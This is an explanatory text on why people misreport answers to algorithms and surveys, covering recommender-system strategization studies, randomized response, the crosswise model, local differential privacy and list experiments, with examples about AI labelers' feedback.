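Users of recommendation systems have a further reason to shade their answers, because their behavior affects what they are shown later. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models this as a repeated game. The platform first commits to a method of choosing recommendations. In each round it recommends something, the user responds, and the platform updates its estimate of what kind of user this is. A naive user chooses whichever response benefits them most in that round, while a strategic user predicts what the platform will eventually conclude from each way of behaving and chooses the one with the best long-run results, allowing for the effort of acting against their own taste.

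In their main example, a film platform sorts viewers into three types: those who watch only horror, only comedy, or both. Suppose a viewer enjoys 80% of horror films and 10% of comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, the platform classifies her as watching both and recommends equal numbers of each, so she enjoys 45 in every 100 recommendations. If she ignores the comedies she likes, the platform classifies her as watching only horror, and she enjoys nearly 80 in every 100. The platform also gains, because it earns money from clicks.

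The platform's records can mislead it when it evaluates a change to its algorithm. Suppose it considers recommending fewer toxic films, and many of the films it would demote are horror. Its records show that this viewer never clicks on comedies, so it expects to lose most of her clicks. But she ignored comedies only because of how the current algorithm would have reacted to a click on one. Under the new algorithm she might click on comedies and ignore horror. Cen and colleagues construct a case in which the platform correctly predicts its current earnings but expects the change to reduce them, when it would increase them.

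They also prove that the change to the algorithm can be tiny. Under certain conditions, the platform's prediction for some possible users is almost as wrong as it could be, even if the platform can model nearly any behaviour. But if users are naive, the error shrinks as the platform's models become more detailed. The proof shows that users this hard to predict could exist, but not how common they are.

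More detailed models can backfire. If the platform adds a category that fits the viewer's disguise but brings her worse recommendations, she has to disguise herself more heavily, and the platform may earn less.

AI developers face the same problem when they reuse feedback. People who think their ratings will adjust a chatbot's tone might answer differently if they thought the ratings would train a replacement for customer-support staff. A reward model trained on the first set of answers could predict the second poorly. Developers can at least record what they told people about the purpose of each set of answers.

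Cen and colleagues suggest removing users' reason to pretend. They call an algorithm *κ-trustworthy* if users gain nothing in the long run by acting strategically and a naive user's long-run payoff is at least κ, a chosen minimum. Without the minimum, a platform that recommended only videos everyone hates would qualify, because pretending would not help its users.

This definition concerns what the algorithm does for users, and Cen and colleagues set aside reputation and other perceptions. But respondents act on what they believe, so a developer could satisfy the definition and still receive false answers from people who don't believe that it does. The reverse can also happen, as with the film viewer, who expects her honest clicks to work against her but need not suspect the platform of anything worse than crude categories.

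### An experiment with a music player

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry tested the theory with two colleagues in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed the behaviour of 657. Half the participants read that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, while the other half read that the researchers wanted to learn what music people in general like.

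Each participant listened to music in two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They told the rest nothing new. The player chose songs at random whatever people did, so the music can't explain the differences between groups.

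Participants who had read about likes and dislikes liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. Expecting recommendations added 3.6 likes or dislikes per person, and 3.0 skips within the first five seconds of a song. People who had read about listening time seemed to vary their listening time more from song to song, but that difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

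People told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people told nothing, although their instructions never mentioned those buttons. The researchers cite this as evidence that participants weren't just doing what the instructions hinted at. Self-interest doesn't explain everything either, because the information had no clearly larger effect on people who expected recommendations than on those who didn't. Some participants may have wanted to give the algorithm what it could use.

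Every like could be sincere even when people press the button more often, so the evidence of false answers comes from a survey at the end of the experiment. One participant had given a thumbs-up during the experiment to a song they hated, because they wanted to hear similar bands. Another said that they had played music they would not normally choose "to throw off an algorithm". A YouTube user described pressing "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they liked, so that the site could not "pigeonhole" them.

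Cox's contractor inverted ratings to ruin the system, while the YouTube user did so to get more varied recommendations. The person who gave the hated song a thumbs-up was even trying to help. A collector who found such answers could not assume the people who gave them were hostile.

About 47% of participants said they adapt their behaviour to influence algorithms on the platforms they normally use. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

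### When people misjudge the algorithm

Strategic classification usually assumes that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested this with 100 people recruited through Prolific. Participants advised a relative on how to divide ten hours between parts of a college application, such as the interview and the cover letter. A bar chart accurately showed them how much weight an AI system gave to each part.

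When the weights were about equal, 35 of 52 people found the best plan. When the weights were unequal, only 6 of 48 did. The hardest version had four parts with unequal weights, and the best plan included eight hours on the interview. Participants gave it about four hours less on average, and 18 of 24 spent time on the least important part, which the best plan left out. The task was hypothetical, so people with a real application at stake might have done better, though they would rarely have such a clear chart.

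Respondents who want to influence an AI system could make similar mistakes, putting effort into answers that hardly matter and neglecting those that do. This doesn't always help the collector, because an institution can do worse when people misjudge its rule than when they game it perfectly, as Ebrahimi and colleagues show. In the test example, someone with a true score of 65 who doesn't know that the pass mark has risen to 70 makes no effort and fails. Raising the mark then rejects a qualified person, although under the rational model it would restore the right group.

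Keeping the rule secret makes such mistakes more likely. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies people who have to estimate an unpublished rule from the data they have. Secrecy also doesn't reliably prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from past decisions.

People may also respond to a rule that no longer applies. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) proves that an institution can make many more mistakes when people react to an average of its past rules. By analogy, a developer that improves its feedback policy may keep receiving answers shaped by the old one.

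*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) replaces the rational respondent with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains and give too much weight to small probabilities. Such a labeler might take a 1-in-5,000 risk of dismissal far more seriously than the earlier calculation suggests, so safe answers could be common even where the real danger is slight.

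Frequent retraining is not a dependable way to keep up with changes in how people shade their answers. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) simulates lenders and loan applicants who gradually adopt whatever strategies succeed. Lenders tend to become strict, which forces good applicants to pay more to qualify. Better detection of faked applications reduces that cost, but faster retraining can lead unqualified applicants to mostly fake their applications.

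### Deliberate signals in everyday use

Recent studies of social media suggest that many users try to influence the algorithm through ordinary clicks. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that people deliberately clicked, searched or skipped to change their feeds, often to make them more varied or relevant. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback", because platforms usually treat it as a spontaneous sign of interest. Someone who quickly skips a video they would have enjoyed, hoping for more variety, gives the platform a false sign of dislike.

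Platforms also offer buttons for direct feedback, but users may not trust them to work. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok's controls, notes earlier reports from users that pressing "Not Interested" didn't stop similar videos from appearing. People who think an honest complaint has no effect have a reason to try something else, such as skipping everything that resembles the unwanted videos.

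Steering an algorithm can take sustained effort. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) reverses the usual order of the game by having the user commit first to a pattern of behaviour, which the algorithm then learns from. The user tries to steer the algorithm towards what they want on reflection, even when something else is more tempting at the moment. Their clicks misrepresent their impulses but are closer to their considered preferences, which a developer may prefer to learn.

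Some people also try to change what others see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said that they had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Activists have also organised campaigns to boost posts that they believe a platform is suppressing. Such coordination makes steering worthwhile when a single false answer would achieve almost nothing.

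Fedorova and colleagues simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and review books. They trained a language model to recommend books, then retrained it on altered data in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers had added niche books to their records. Readers who really preferred niche books got much better recommendations, while the model's overall accuracy hardly changed. A developer who monitored only overall accuracy would probably have missed the campaign.

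## Estimating hidden answers with randomized response

People who fear reprisal give safe answers because the collector can see what each of them said. *Indirect questioning* hides each person's true answer but still lets researchers estimate how common each true answer is in the group. One form is *randomized response*, in which a chance device, such as a die, partly determines each answer.

### Warner's spinner

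*Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) introduced the method for questions that people evade because an honest answer would reveal too much. Warner expected reassurance from interviewers to help only to a limited extent, and instead proposed asking each person for less information.

Suppose a collector wants to know how many of its labelers have ever deliberately chosen the worse output. Warner's procedure would have three steps:

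1. The collector gives each labeler a spinner that points to "I have done this" with probability *p* and to "I have never done this" with probability 1 − *p*.
2. The labeler spins it where nobody else can see.
3. The labeler says "yes" if the spinner points to the statement that is true of them, and "no" if it doesn't. They never reveal which statement it was.

A "yes" can come from someone who has done it or from someone who hasn't, but the collector knows *p* and can work backwards. If π is the true share who have done it, then

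share saying yes = π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*).

Solving for π gives

estimate = (observed yes share + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1).

With *p* = 1 this is a direct question. With *p* = 0.5 both groups say "yes" equally often and the answers contain no information. For *n* people, the variance of the estimate is

π(1 − π)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(2*p* − 1)²).

The left-hand term is the ordinary sampling error of any survey, and the other is the noise from the spinner.

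With *p* = 0.75, a true share of 30% and 1,000 labelers, about 225 of the 300 who have done it say "yes", and so do about 175 of the other 700. The observed share is 40%, and the estimate is (0.40 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 30%. Its standard error is 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a direct question that everyone answers truthfully. The collector would need about 4.6 times as many people to match the direct question's precision.

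Randomized response can still be worthwhile, because a larger sample reduces noise but not the error from lying. If a fifth of the 300 deny it when asked directly, the direct question gives 24% however many people answer. In this example, if everyone obeys the spinner, randomized response has the smaller typical error once lying shifts the direct estimate by more than about 2.8 points.

Warner made similar comparisons. In one, 60% of a population belong to group A, and a tenth of the others falsely claim to when asked directly. With 1,000 people, randomized response has about a fifth of the mean squared error of direct questioning if *p* = 0.9, but more than three times as much as direct questioning if *p* = 0.6.

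### Forced answers and birthdays

In the *forced-response* version, chance decides whether a person answers the question at all. For example, a labeler rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1, says "no" on a 6, and answers truthfully on any other number. The estimator is

(observed yes share − chance of a forced yes) / (1 − chance of a forced yes − chance of a forced no).

If 30% have the trait, about 36.7% say "yes", and the formula returns 30%.

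Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, adapted randomized response to an online survey. Respondents mentally chose one of twelve numbered fields, then clicked a button that revealed an instruction in every field. The website therefore had no record of which instruction applied to each respondent.

*Sensitive Survey Questions with Auxiliary Information* (Chou, Imai and Rosenfeld, 2017) describes a simpler script with a coin. Voters say "yes" if the coin lands heads or if they voted for a particular measure, and otherwise say "no". Because chance never forces a "no", that answer implies that the person did not vote for the measure, and anyone who is frightened can see that it is the safe one to give.

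The *crosswise model* replaces the randomizing device with a harmless question. A labeler reads "Have you ever deliberately chosen the worse output?" and "Was your mother born in January or February?", and reports only whether the two answers are the same or different. Neither report looks like an admission, because the collector doesn't know when the labeler's mother was born. The collector does know roughly what share *p* of people have birthdays in those months, so Warner's estimator applies with "same" in place of "yes".

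### When people ignore the spinner

Warner's calculations assumed that people protected this way tell the truth. Suppose that a fifth of the labelers who have deliberately chosen worse outputs say "no" whatever the spinner shows. The other 240 produce 180 "yes" answers, and the 700 who have never done it produce 175. The observed share of "yes" answers is now 35.5%, and the estimate falls to 21%.

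If the same 60 people lied in answer to a direct question, the estimate would be 24%, so the spinner has made the bias worse. Even in a group where nobody has the trait, a quarter of the answers should be "yes", and the formula subtracts that quarter. Someone who never says "yes" therefore counts as minus half a person rather than zero, and if everyone said "no", the estimate would be −50%. In this example, the spinner has to reduce the number of liars by a third to match the bias of the direct question.

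People with nothing to hide may also refuse to say "yes". If everyone else follows the spinner's instructions, 56% of those who say "yes" have chosen worse outputs on purpose, compared with 12.5% of those who say "no", so saying "yes" makes a labeler look more suspicious. A labeler who has never done this must still say "yes" if the spinner points to "I have never done this", whereas they could answer a direct question with "no".

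*When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments in which randomized response often produced lower estimates than direct questions, and some estimates that were less accurate or even negative. In one experiment, the researchers traced the problem to respondents' concern that others would read an innocent answer as an admission. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable or merely presented that way. A simple change to the procedure that addressed the concern reduced the problem.

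*Eliciting Private Information with Noise* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2013) uses a model to show how randomization can encourage honesty in people with a trait and discourage it in people without it. A person gains λ from answering truthfully and loses ξ multiplied by the probability that the interviewer assigns to their having the trait. If the interviewer takes direct answers at face value, a denial lowers that probability from 100% to 0%, so someone with the trait tells the truth only if λ is at least ξ. In the labeler example, saying "no" instead of "yes" lowers it by about 44 percentage points, so λ only has to be at least about 0.44ξ. But people without the trait now have the same incentive to say "no" whenever the spinner requires a "yes".

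Blume and colleagues also tested the idea in a laboratory, where they could assign the trait and influence the payoffs. People with the trait answered truthfully more often with randomization than without it. But the answers contained less information about who had the trait, because the extra honesty did not make up for the noise that randomization added. Many people with the trait lied even when the payoffs were supposed to make honesty worthwhile.

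By asking several questions, researchers can sometimes correct for people who ignore the procedure. With Warner's spinner at *p* = 0.75, an honest person with none of six traits has only an 18% chance of answering "no" all six times. If more people do so than expected, this suggests that some are ignoring the spinner. Kellogg Insight's *Surveying Sensitive Topics* describes a statistical model by Böckenholt and van der Heijden that accounts for such people. For six questions about rule-breaking, its estimates were 6% to 70% higher than the standard method's. The correction depends on assumptions about who ignores the procedure, and people with several of the traits may behave differently from people with none.

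### False admissions

Many evaluations of indirect questioning treat a higher estimate as more accurate, assuming that people deny bad behaviour but never falsely admit to it. The crosswise model did well by that standard. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, tested the assumption with two questions to which almost nobody could truthfully answer "yes". They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ and whether they had ever had Chagas disease, which is very rare in Germany.

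When asked directly, none of 548 people reported a donated organ, and 2 of 547 reported the disease. The crosswise model estimated 8% and 5%. Its estimate of excessive drinking was also 12 percentage points higher than the direct question's, which earlier researchers would have counted as a success.

Random answers are one possible cause. Someone who chooses between "same" and "different" at random adds half a person to the estimate, whatever the value of *p*. If this were the only cause, about 16% of respondents would have answered the organ question at random, and about 10% the disease question. Höglinger and Diekmann found no single cause but suspected a mixture, including birthday questions that didn't produce the expected share of "yes" answers and people who rushed through the instructions.

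Höglinger and Jann could compare answers with what people had done. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed data from 6,152 of them. In one game, players privately predicted the roll of a die and received $2 if they reported being right. Only one in six should have won, and the surplus of claimed wins showed that about a quarter of the players had cheated. The researchers then asked the players whether they had reported honestly, either directly or by one of three indirect methods.

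Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly. The crosswise model identified almost 30% of them and estimated that about 15% of all players had cheated, which was closer to the truth than any other method's estimate. But it also counted 10.7% of the honest players as cheaters. Honest players made up three quarters of the sample, so these false positives account for about 8 of the 15 percentage points and partly explain why the estimate was closer to the truth.

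In the other game, players won by rolling a six, and they could tell that the website might record the roll. Only about 5% cheated, and direct questions measured that rate accurately. The crosswise estimate was about 8 percentage points too high, and the forced-response estimate was slightly below zero. Overall, Höglinger and Jann found that none of the indirect methods classified people more accurately than direct questions.

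In this second game, about 70% of cheaters admitted cheating when asked directly, perhaps because they knew the researchers could catch a lie. The indirect methods produced lower admission rates, although the differences were at most marginally significant. Höglinger and Jann suggest that randomization may have given some people a safe way to lie. A collector that can check some answers should therefore be cautious about randomizing them.

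Other evidence is more favourable. Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth*, asked 1,946 people at German universities whether they had crossed the street against a "Don't Walk" sign in front of a child in the past year. They told about half to answer honestly and the rest to make the best impression they could. Among people asked directly, the instruction to make a good impression reduced the share who admitted it from 35% to 16%. With the crosswise model, the estimate fell only from 46% to 42%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

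Random answering is unlikely to explain why the honest group's crosswise estimate was so much higher than its direct one. About 70% of respondents would have had to answer at random for that alone to raise a true 35% to 46%. The resistance to faking is harder to interpret, because people who wanted to fake but couldn't work out how may have chosen at random. That would give an estimate of 50%, close to the honest group's 46%. Repeating the test on a much rarer behaviour would separate honest answers from failed attempts to lie.

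In the crosswise design, it was safer to answer that you agreed with both statements or neither than with exactly one. The harmless statement was "I was born in November or December", which is true of about 16% of people. If 46% had crossed against the sign, someone who agreed with exactly one statement had about an 82% chance of having done so, compared with about 14% for someone who agreed with both or neither. Hoffmann and colleagues think few people could work this out during a short survey. Labelers who answer such questions every week, and can discuss them online, would be more likely to work it out.

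In *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, Schnell and Thomas combined results for 141 items and found that the crosswise model gave estimates averaging 4.9 percentage points higher than direct questions did. Some of that gap may come from more honest answers, but false admissions could also produce it. If an item applies to almost nobody, one respondent in ten answering at random would raise the estimate by nearly 5 points.

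Randomized response can work well in the field. *Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Imai, 2015) compared a survey of Mississippi voters with official results, and randomized response was among the least biased methods. It may not work as well in other populations, but a collector can test it on its own respondents by adding a question whose true answer is "no" for nearly everyone, as Höglinger and Diekmann did.

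### Local differential privacy

Warner's spinner also meets a newer privacy standard called *local differential privacy*. "Local" means that the noise enters each answer before the collector receives it. A procedure meets the standard at level ε if, for any possible report *r* and any two true answers *x* and *y*,

P(report *r* when the truth is *x*) ≤ e^ε × P(report *r* when the truth is *y*).

A smaller ε means more privacy. With *p* = 0.75, a person with the trait says "yes" with probability 0.75, and a person without it says "yes" with probability 0.25. These probabilities are reversed for "no", so the ratio of the larger to the smaller is 3 for either answer, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

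Two coin flips achieve the same thing. The respondent flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. They give their true answer half the time because the first flip requires it, and another quarter of the time because the second flip happens to match it, which makes 75% in total.

The guarantee means that a single answer can multiply or divide the collector's odds that someone has the trait by at most 3, whatever the collector knew beforehand. If the collector starts with a 30% estimate, or odds of 3 to 7, a "yes" raises the odds to 9 to 7, which is the 56% calculated earlier.

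The voters' coin script doesn't meet the standard for any value of ε, because a person who voted for the measure never says "no", which makes the ratio for that answer infinite. The crosswise model meets the standard only if the collector can't look up the answer to the harmless question. An employer usually knows its employees' birthdays, so a question about an employee's own birthday is a poor choice.

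Greater privacy makes the estimate less precise and disobedience more damaging. The table uses the earlier example, in which 30% of 1,000 labelers have chosen worse outputs on purpose.

| *p* | ε | Chance that an honest "yes" comes from someone with the trait | Standard error, in points | Estimate if a fifth of those with the trait always say "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% | 7.9 | 12% |
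| 0.75 | 1.1 | 56% | 3.1 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 79% | 1.9 | 23% |
| 1 (direct question) | no limit | 100% | 1.4 | 24% |

The last column holds the number of disobedient people constant. If lowering *p* leads enough of them to cooperate, the estimate could improve instead.

### Randomizing a preference comparison

The same method can hide which of two outputs a labeler prefers. Software on the labeler's own phone or computer leaves the choice unchanged with probability 0.75, reverses it with probability 0.25, and sends only the result. If the collector never receives the original choice, it can't disclose that choice later, even under a court order.

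Suppose 55% of 1,000 labelers prefer A and each answer has a 25% chance of being flipped. The collector receives about 52.5% for A, and Warner's formula recovers 55%. A reward model trained on the uncorrected answers would learn a score gap of 0.10 instead of 0.20, but the collector chose the flip rate and can correct for it in training. Even with the correction, the standard error rises from about 1.6 to 3.2 points, so the collector can no longer confidently tell this majority from an even split.

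Repetition weakens the protection. Suppose a labeler answers nine comparisons about criticism of their government and honestly prefers the critical output every time. Even if the software decides independently whether to reverse each choice, a collector that guesses the labeler's view from the majority of the nine reports will be right about 95% of the time at *p* = 0.75. To keep the total ε for all nine answers at 1.1, the software would have to keep each choice with a probability of 0.53. The collector would then need roughly 270 times as many comparisons as it would without noise, compared with 4 times as many at *p* = 0.75.

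This makes the method much more practical when many people each answer a few sensitive questions, as a chatbot's users might, than when a few dozen labelers each judge thousands of outputs. A collector could limit this drawback by randomizing only the sensitive comparisons. The noise hides only the choice itself, so a written explanation sent with it could still reveal what the labeler thinks.

Randomization gives more influence to anyone who bypasses the software. To correct for the noise at *p* = 0.75, the collector in effect counts each report of A as 1.5 votes for A and each report of B as −0.5. These values average out correctly for people whose choices go through the software. But someone who makes their device always send B subtracts half a vote from A with each report, whereas an ordinary vote for B would add nothing to A's total. Because the two reports differ by 2 votes instead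 of 1, a person who controls the report has twice the usual influence, or five times the usual influence at *p* = 0.6.

### Whether people believe the protection

Quatember (2018), in *A discussion of the two different aspects of privacy protection*, distinguishes the protection a method offers, which determines how precise the estimate is, from the protection people think it offers, which determines whether they cooperate. A collector who adds protection that people don't notice can therefore make the estimate less precise without getting more honest answers.

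Hoffmann and colleagues measured perceived protection by asking participants to rate the confidentiality of their answers from 1 to 7. Among those told to answer honestly, the average was 4.8 with the crosswise model and 4.7 with a direct question, which was not a statistically significant difference. Among those told to make a good impression, the averages were 4.4 and 3.8, a significant difference. The researchers suggest that the survey's anonymity may have already reassured the honest groups, and that participants had nothing to compare their format with because each person saw only one.

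Hoffmann and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people were poor at judging how the odds of a randomizing device affect their privacy, except when the odds were extreme. So a collector that lowers *p* from 0.75 to 0.6 would more than double its standard error, perhaps without making respondents feel safer. Kellogg Insight reports that in the survey Böckenholt and van der Heijden analysed, honesty was related to education and to how clear the instructions were, and that some respondents did not believe they were anonymous.

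Comparisons between questioning methods can't isolate the effect of belief, because a crosswise question is also harder to understand than a direct one. In a cleaner experiment, software would randomly flip some of everyone's choices in the same way, and the researcher would explain this to a random half of the participants. Some pairs would include one clearly better output. If the people who received the explanation chose the better output more often, after correcting for the flips, the explanation must have improved their answers. Asking them afterwards whether they believed it would help show why.

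Software reduces mistakes but creates another trust problem. People who toss their own coin can see that the result is random and that nobody else is watching. With the collector's app, they have to trust the collector to discard their original choice, which distrustful respondents doubt it will do. An independent organisation could write or inspect the software, but respondents would then have to trust that organisation.

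Labelers who fully believe the guarantee may still have reason to lie. Randomized response hides each person's true answer while letting the collector estimate the group's answers, so it can reassure a labeler who is afraid of being identified. It doesn't reassure a customer-support worker who expects the finished system to replace the whole team, because that worker is afraid of what the collector will do with the group's answers, which the method is designed to make accurate.

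## Estimating hidden answers with list experiments

A *list experiment* also hides each person's answer, but respondents don't need a coin or a die. They read a list of statements and report how many apply to them, without saying which. Only some lists include the sensitive statement, and the collector compares the average counts from lists with and without it.

### Counting statements

Suppose an AI developer wants to know how many of its labelers support its plan to train a customer-service system on their ratings. It divides 1,000 labelers at random into two groups of 500. One group reads four ordinary statements:

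- I concentrate best in the morning.
- I prefer hourly pay to payment by the task.
- I enjoy judging jokes.
- I like short answers better than long ones.

The other group reads the same four and a fifth, "I support the company's plan to train a customer-service system on our ratings." Because the division is random, the ordinary statements should add about the same amount to each group's average. The rest of the difference comes from the fifth statement, so

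share who support the plan = mean count with the longer list − mean count with the shorter list.

If the means are 2.35 and 2.10, the estimate is 25%. If 40% say they support the plan when the developer asks directly, the direct question seems to overstate support by 15 percentage points.

This *difference-in-means* estimate is imprecise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, its standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either way. Support could plausibly be from 13% to 37%. If the 40% comes from another 1,000 labelers, the interval for the overstatement runs from about 2 to 28 points. The developer can be fairly confident that some labelers overstate their support, but can't tell whether they are a handful or most of the apparent supporters. With 2,000 people per group, the estimate's margin would shrink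 to about 6 points. Reducing it to 5 would take about 3,100 per group.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reviewed more than 30 years of list experiments and calculated that a typical one with 2,000 people has a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision, because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and the ordinary statements add noise to every answer.

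A biased direct question can come closer to the truth than an unbiased list experiment. With 1,000 people, the direct question has a smaller typical error than the list experiment unless its bias exceeds 5.6 points, according to *Errata*, a published set of corrections to the review. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points.

A *double list experiment* recovers some of the lost precision. Everyone answers two lists with different ordinary statements, and researchers add the sensitive statement to one of the lists, chosen at random for each person. Because everyone supplies information about the sensitive statement, the variance is roughly halved. In the labeler example, the margin would fall from 12 points to about 9.

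### When a count misleads

The estimate relies on the assumptions that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and that people count the sensitive statement truthfully.

A small failure of the first assumption can change the estimate a lot. If people with the longer list overlook an average of 0.1 ordinary statements each, perhaps because they are hurrying, estimated support falls from 25% to 15%. The gap between the list estimate and the answers to the direct question then looks like evidence of more lying, even though nobody has lied.

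The second assumption is most likely to fail when a labeler agrees with all five statements or none of them, because answering 5 reveals that they support the plan and answering 0 reveals that they don't. Researchers call these problems *ceiling* and *floor effects*. Labelers here want to hide opposition, so the floor effect is the problem. If each ordinary statement is true of about half of people, independently of the others, about 4% of those with the longer list should answer 0. If all of these labelers answer 1 instead to hide their opposition, estimated support rises from 25% to 29%.

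Researchers reduce this risk by choosing ordinary statements that rarely go together. The developer could replace the statement about jokes with "I concentrate best late at night", so that hardly anyone agrees with everything and fewer people agree with nothing. This also makes the counts less variable. The developer should avoid statements it can check in its own records, such as "I usually start work before nine", because it could subtract the known answer from the count.

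Careless answers distort the result too. People who pick a number at random average 2 on the four-statement list and 2.5 on the five-statement list, so random answers push the estimate towards 50%, as they do with the crosswise model.

### A test against an official vote

To test these methods, researchers need a sensitive question with a known answer. Mississippi voters provided one in November 2011, when they decided whether the state constitution should declare that life begins at conception. A poll the day before the vote found that 44% of likely voters planned to oppose the measure, but almost 58% of voters rejected it.

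Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used official records to find people who had voted, and interviewed 2,655 of them by telephone. They chose 19 counties where opposition had been unusually high for places that favoured the Republican candidate for governor, because voters there might be especially reluctant to admit their opposition. They asked how people had voted in four ways: by direct question, list experiment, randomized response and *endorsement experiment*.

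In an endorsement experiment, researchers never ask the sensitive question. Everyone in this one rated the governor, Phil Bryant, but only half were told that he had campaigned for the measure. Rosenfeld and colleagues took lower ratings from that half as a sign of opposition to the measure, and no one's rating could reveal how they had voted.

In the 19 counties together, 65.3% had voted "no". The errors below are averages across the counties, after the researchers weighted the answers to make the sample more representative.

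| Method | Average error in the share voting "no" | People who gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 23.6 points too low | 19% |
| List experiment | 14.9 points too low | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 6.9 points too high | under 1% |
| Randomized response | 4.0 points too high | 13% |

All three indirect methods did better than the direct question, but the list experiment removed little more than a third of the direct question's error. The list also failed a test of its assumptions. Among people who heard all five items, about 5% said that all five applied to them, so all four ordinary items must have applied to at least that many. But only 2% of those who heard just the four ordinary items said that all four applied. This difference was too large to put down to chance, and Rosenfeld and colleagues could not explain it. The poor result may therefore be due more to this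 list than to the method.

The endorsement experiment was accurate on average but depended heavily on a statistical model. Among people who heard about the governor's campaign, 63% had a favourable opinion of him, compared with 67% of the rest. The researchers had to convert such small shifts into an estimate of how many people opposed the measure, and had to assume that people who disliked the governor's position had voted against the measure. The estimates were about half as precise as those from randomized response with the same number of people.

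Randomized response did best, although its script told people to answer "yes" if their coin landed heads, and only an opponent could answer "no". Of those who reported a practice toss, 65% said "heads", so some people may not have tossed the coin. Allowing for people who simply said "heads" lowers the estimated "no" vote to about 55%, which is about 10 points below the official result but still closer than the direct question's estimate.

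Only 5.3% of the people the researchers tried to reach took part. Low participation could have shifted every method's estimate in the same direction, but it can't easily explain the differences between methods, because the researchers assigned the questions at random. The errors in this study are a poor guide to the size of errors in other surveys, since the researchers looked for places where people were likely to hide their votes.

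Besides estimating votes, the endorsement design can measure distrust of a developer. Imai describes an example from Afghanistan in which one group rated a plan to reform the country's prisons and another rated the same plan after hearing that it came from ISAF, the NATO-led military force. An AI developer could ask labelers to rate a proposal for reviewing disputed answers, and tell only half of the labelers that the proposal came from the developer. Lower ratings from that half would suggest distrust that labelers might not admit if the developer asked them directly.

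### When people hide their answers

The Mississippi voters had no obvious reason to fear punishment, yet many of them hid how they had voted. In other surveys, people answer questions that look just as sensitive honestly. Blair and colleagues call the gap between direct answers and the truth *sensitivity bias* when it arises because the question is sensitive, and they argue that a person's answer suffers from it only if all four of these conditions hold:

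1. The person has someone in mind while answering, such as an interviewer, an employer, the government or even themselves.
2. They think this person or organisation can learn their answer, at least approximately.
3. They think it prefers a particular answer.
4. They expect a cost, such as embarrassment, a fine or violence, if they don't give that answer.

A labeler who judges criticism of their own government under their real name may meet all four conditions. A labeler comparing two soup recipes probably doesn't meet the third, because there is no official view on soup. A list experiment addresses the second condition by making the labeler's answer hard to infer, but it doesn't help if the labeler can't admit the truth to themselves.

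Respondents react to whoever they believe is collecting their answers, and that belief may be wrong. Blair and colleagues found that participants in Afrobarometer, a series of opinion surveys in African countries, had widely differing beliefs about who sponsored it. A developer that hires labelers through contractors could face the same confusion. Some labelers might worry about the contractor, others about the developer and others about a government.

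The theory explains false answers given for self-protection but not sabotage, because someone who reverses comparisons to spoil a system is defying the collector's preference rather than giving in to it. The same person could spoil a list experiment. In the labeler example, changing a truthful 0 to a 5 on the longer list would move the estimate by one percentage point, ten times as much as one false answer to a direct question put to 1,000 people.

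Blair and colleagues also compared list experiments with direct questions across many subjects. They collected published and unpublished experiments up to the end of 2017, and analysed 264 in which the original researchers had expected people to overstate or understate something. A positive difference in the table means more people agreed when asked directly than the list experiment implied.

| Subject | Expected distortion | Experiments | Average difference, in points (95% interval) |
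|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian governments | Overstated | 21 | +14 (7 to 21) |
| Opposition to authoritarian governments | Understated | 13 | −8 (−16 to 0) |
| Selling one's vote | Understated | 19 | −8 (−13 to −4) |
| Voting in an election | Overstated | 10 | +7 (−1 to 14) |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | 9 | +4 (−2 to 9) |
| Religious prejudice | Understated | 12 | −1 (−7 to 4) |
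| All subjects | Overstated | 68 | +12 (8 to 15) |
| All subjects | Understated | 196 | −4 (−5 to −2) |

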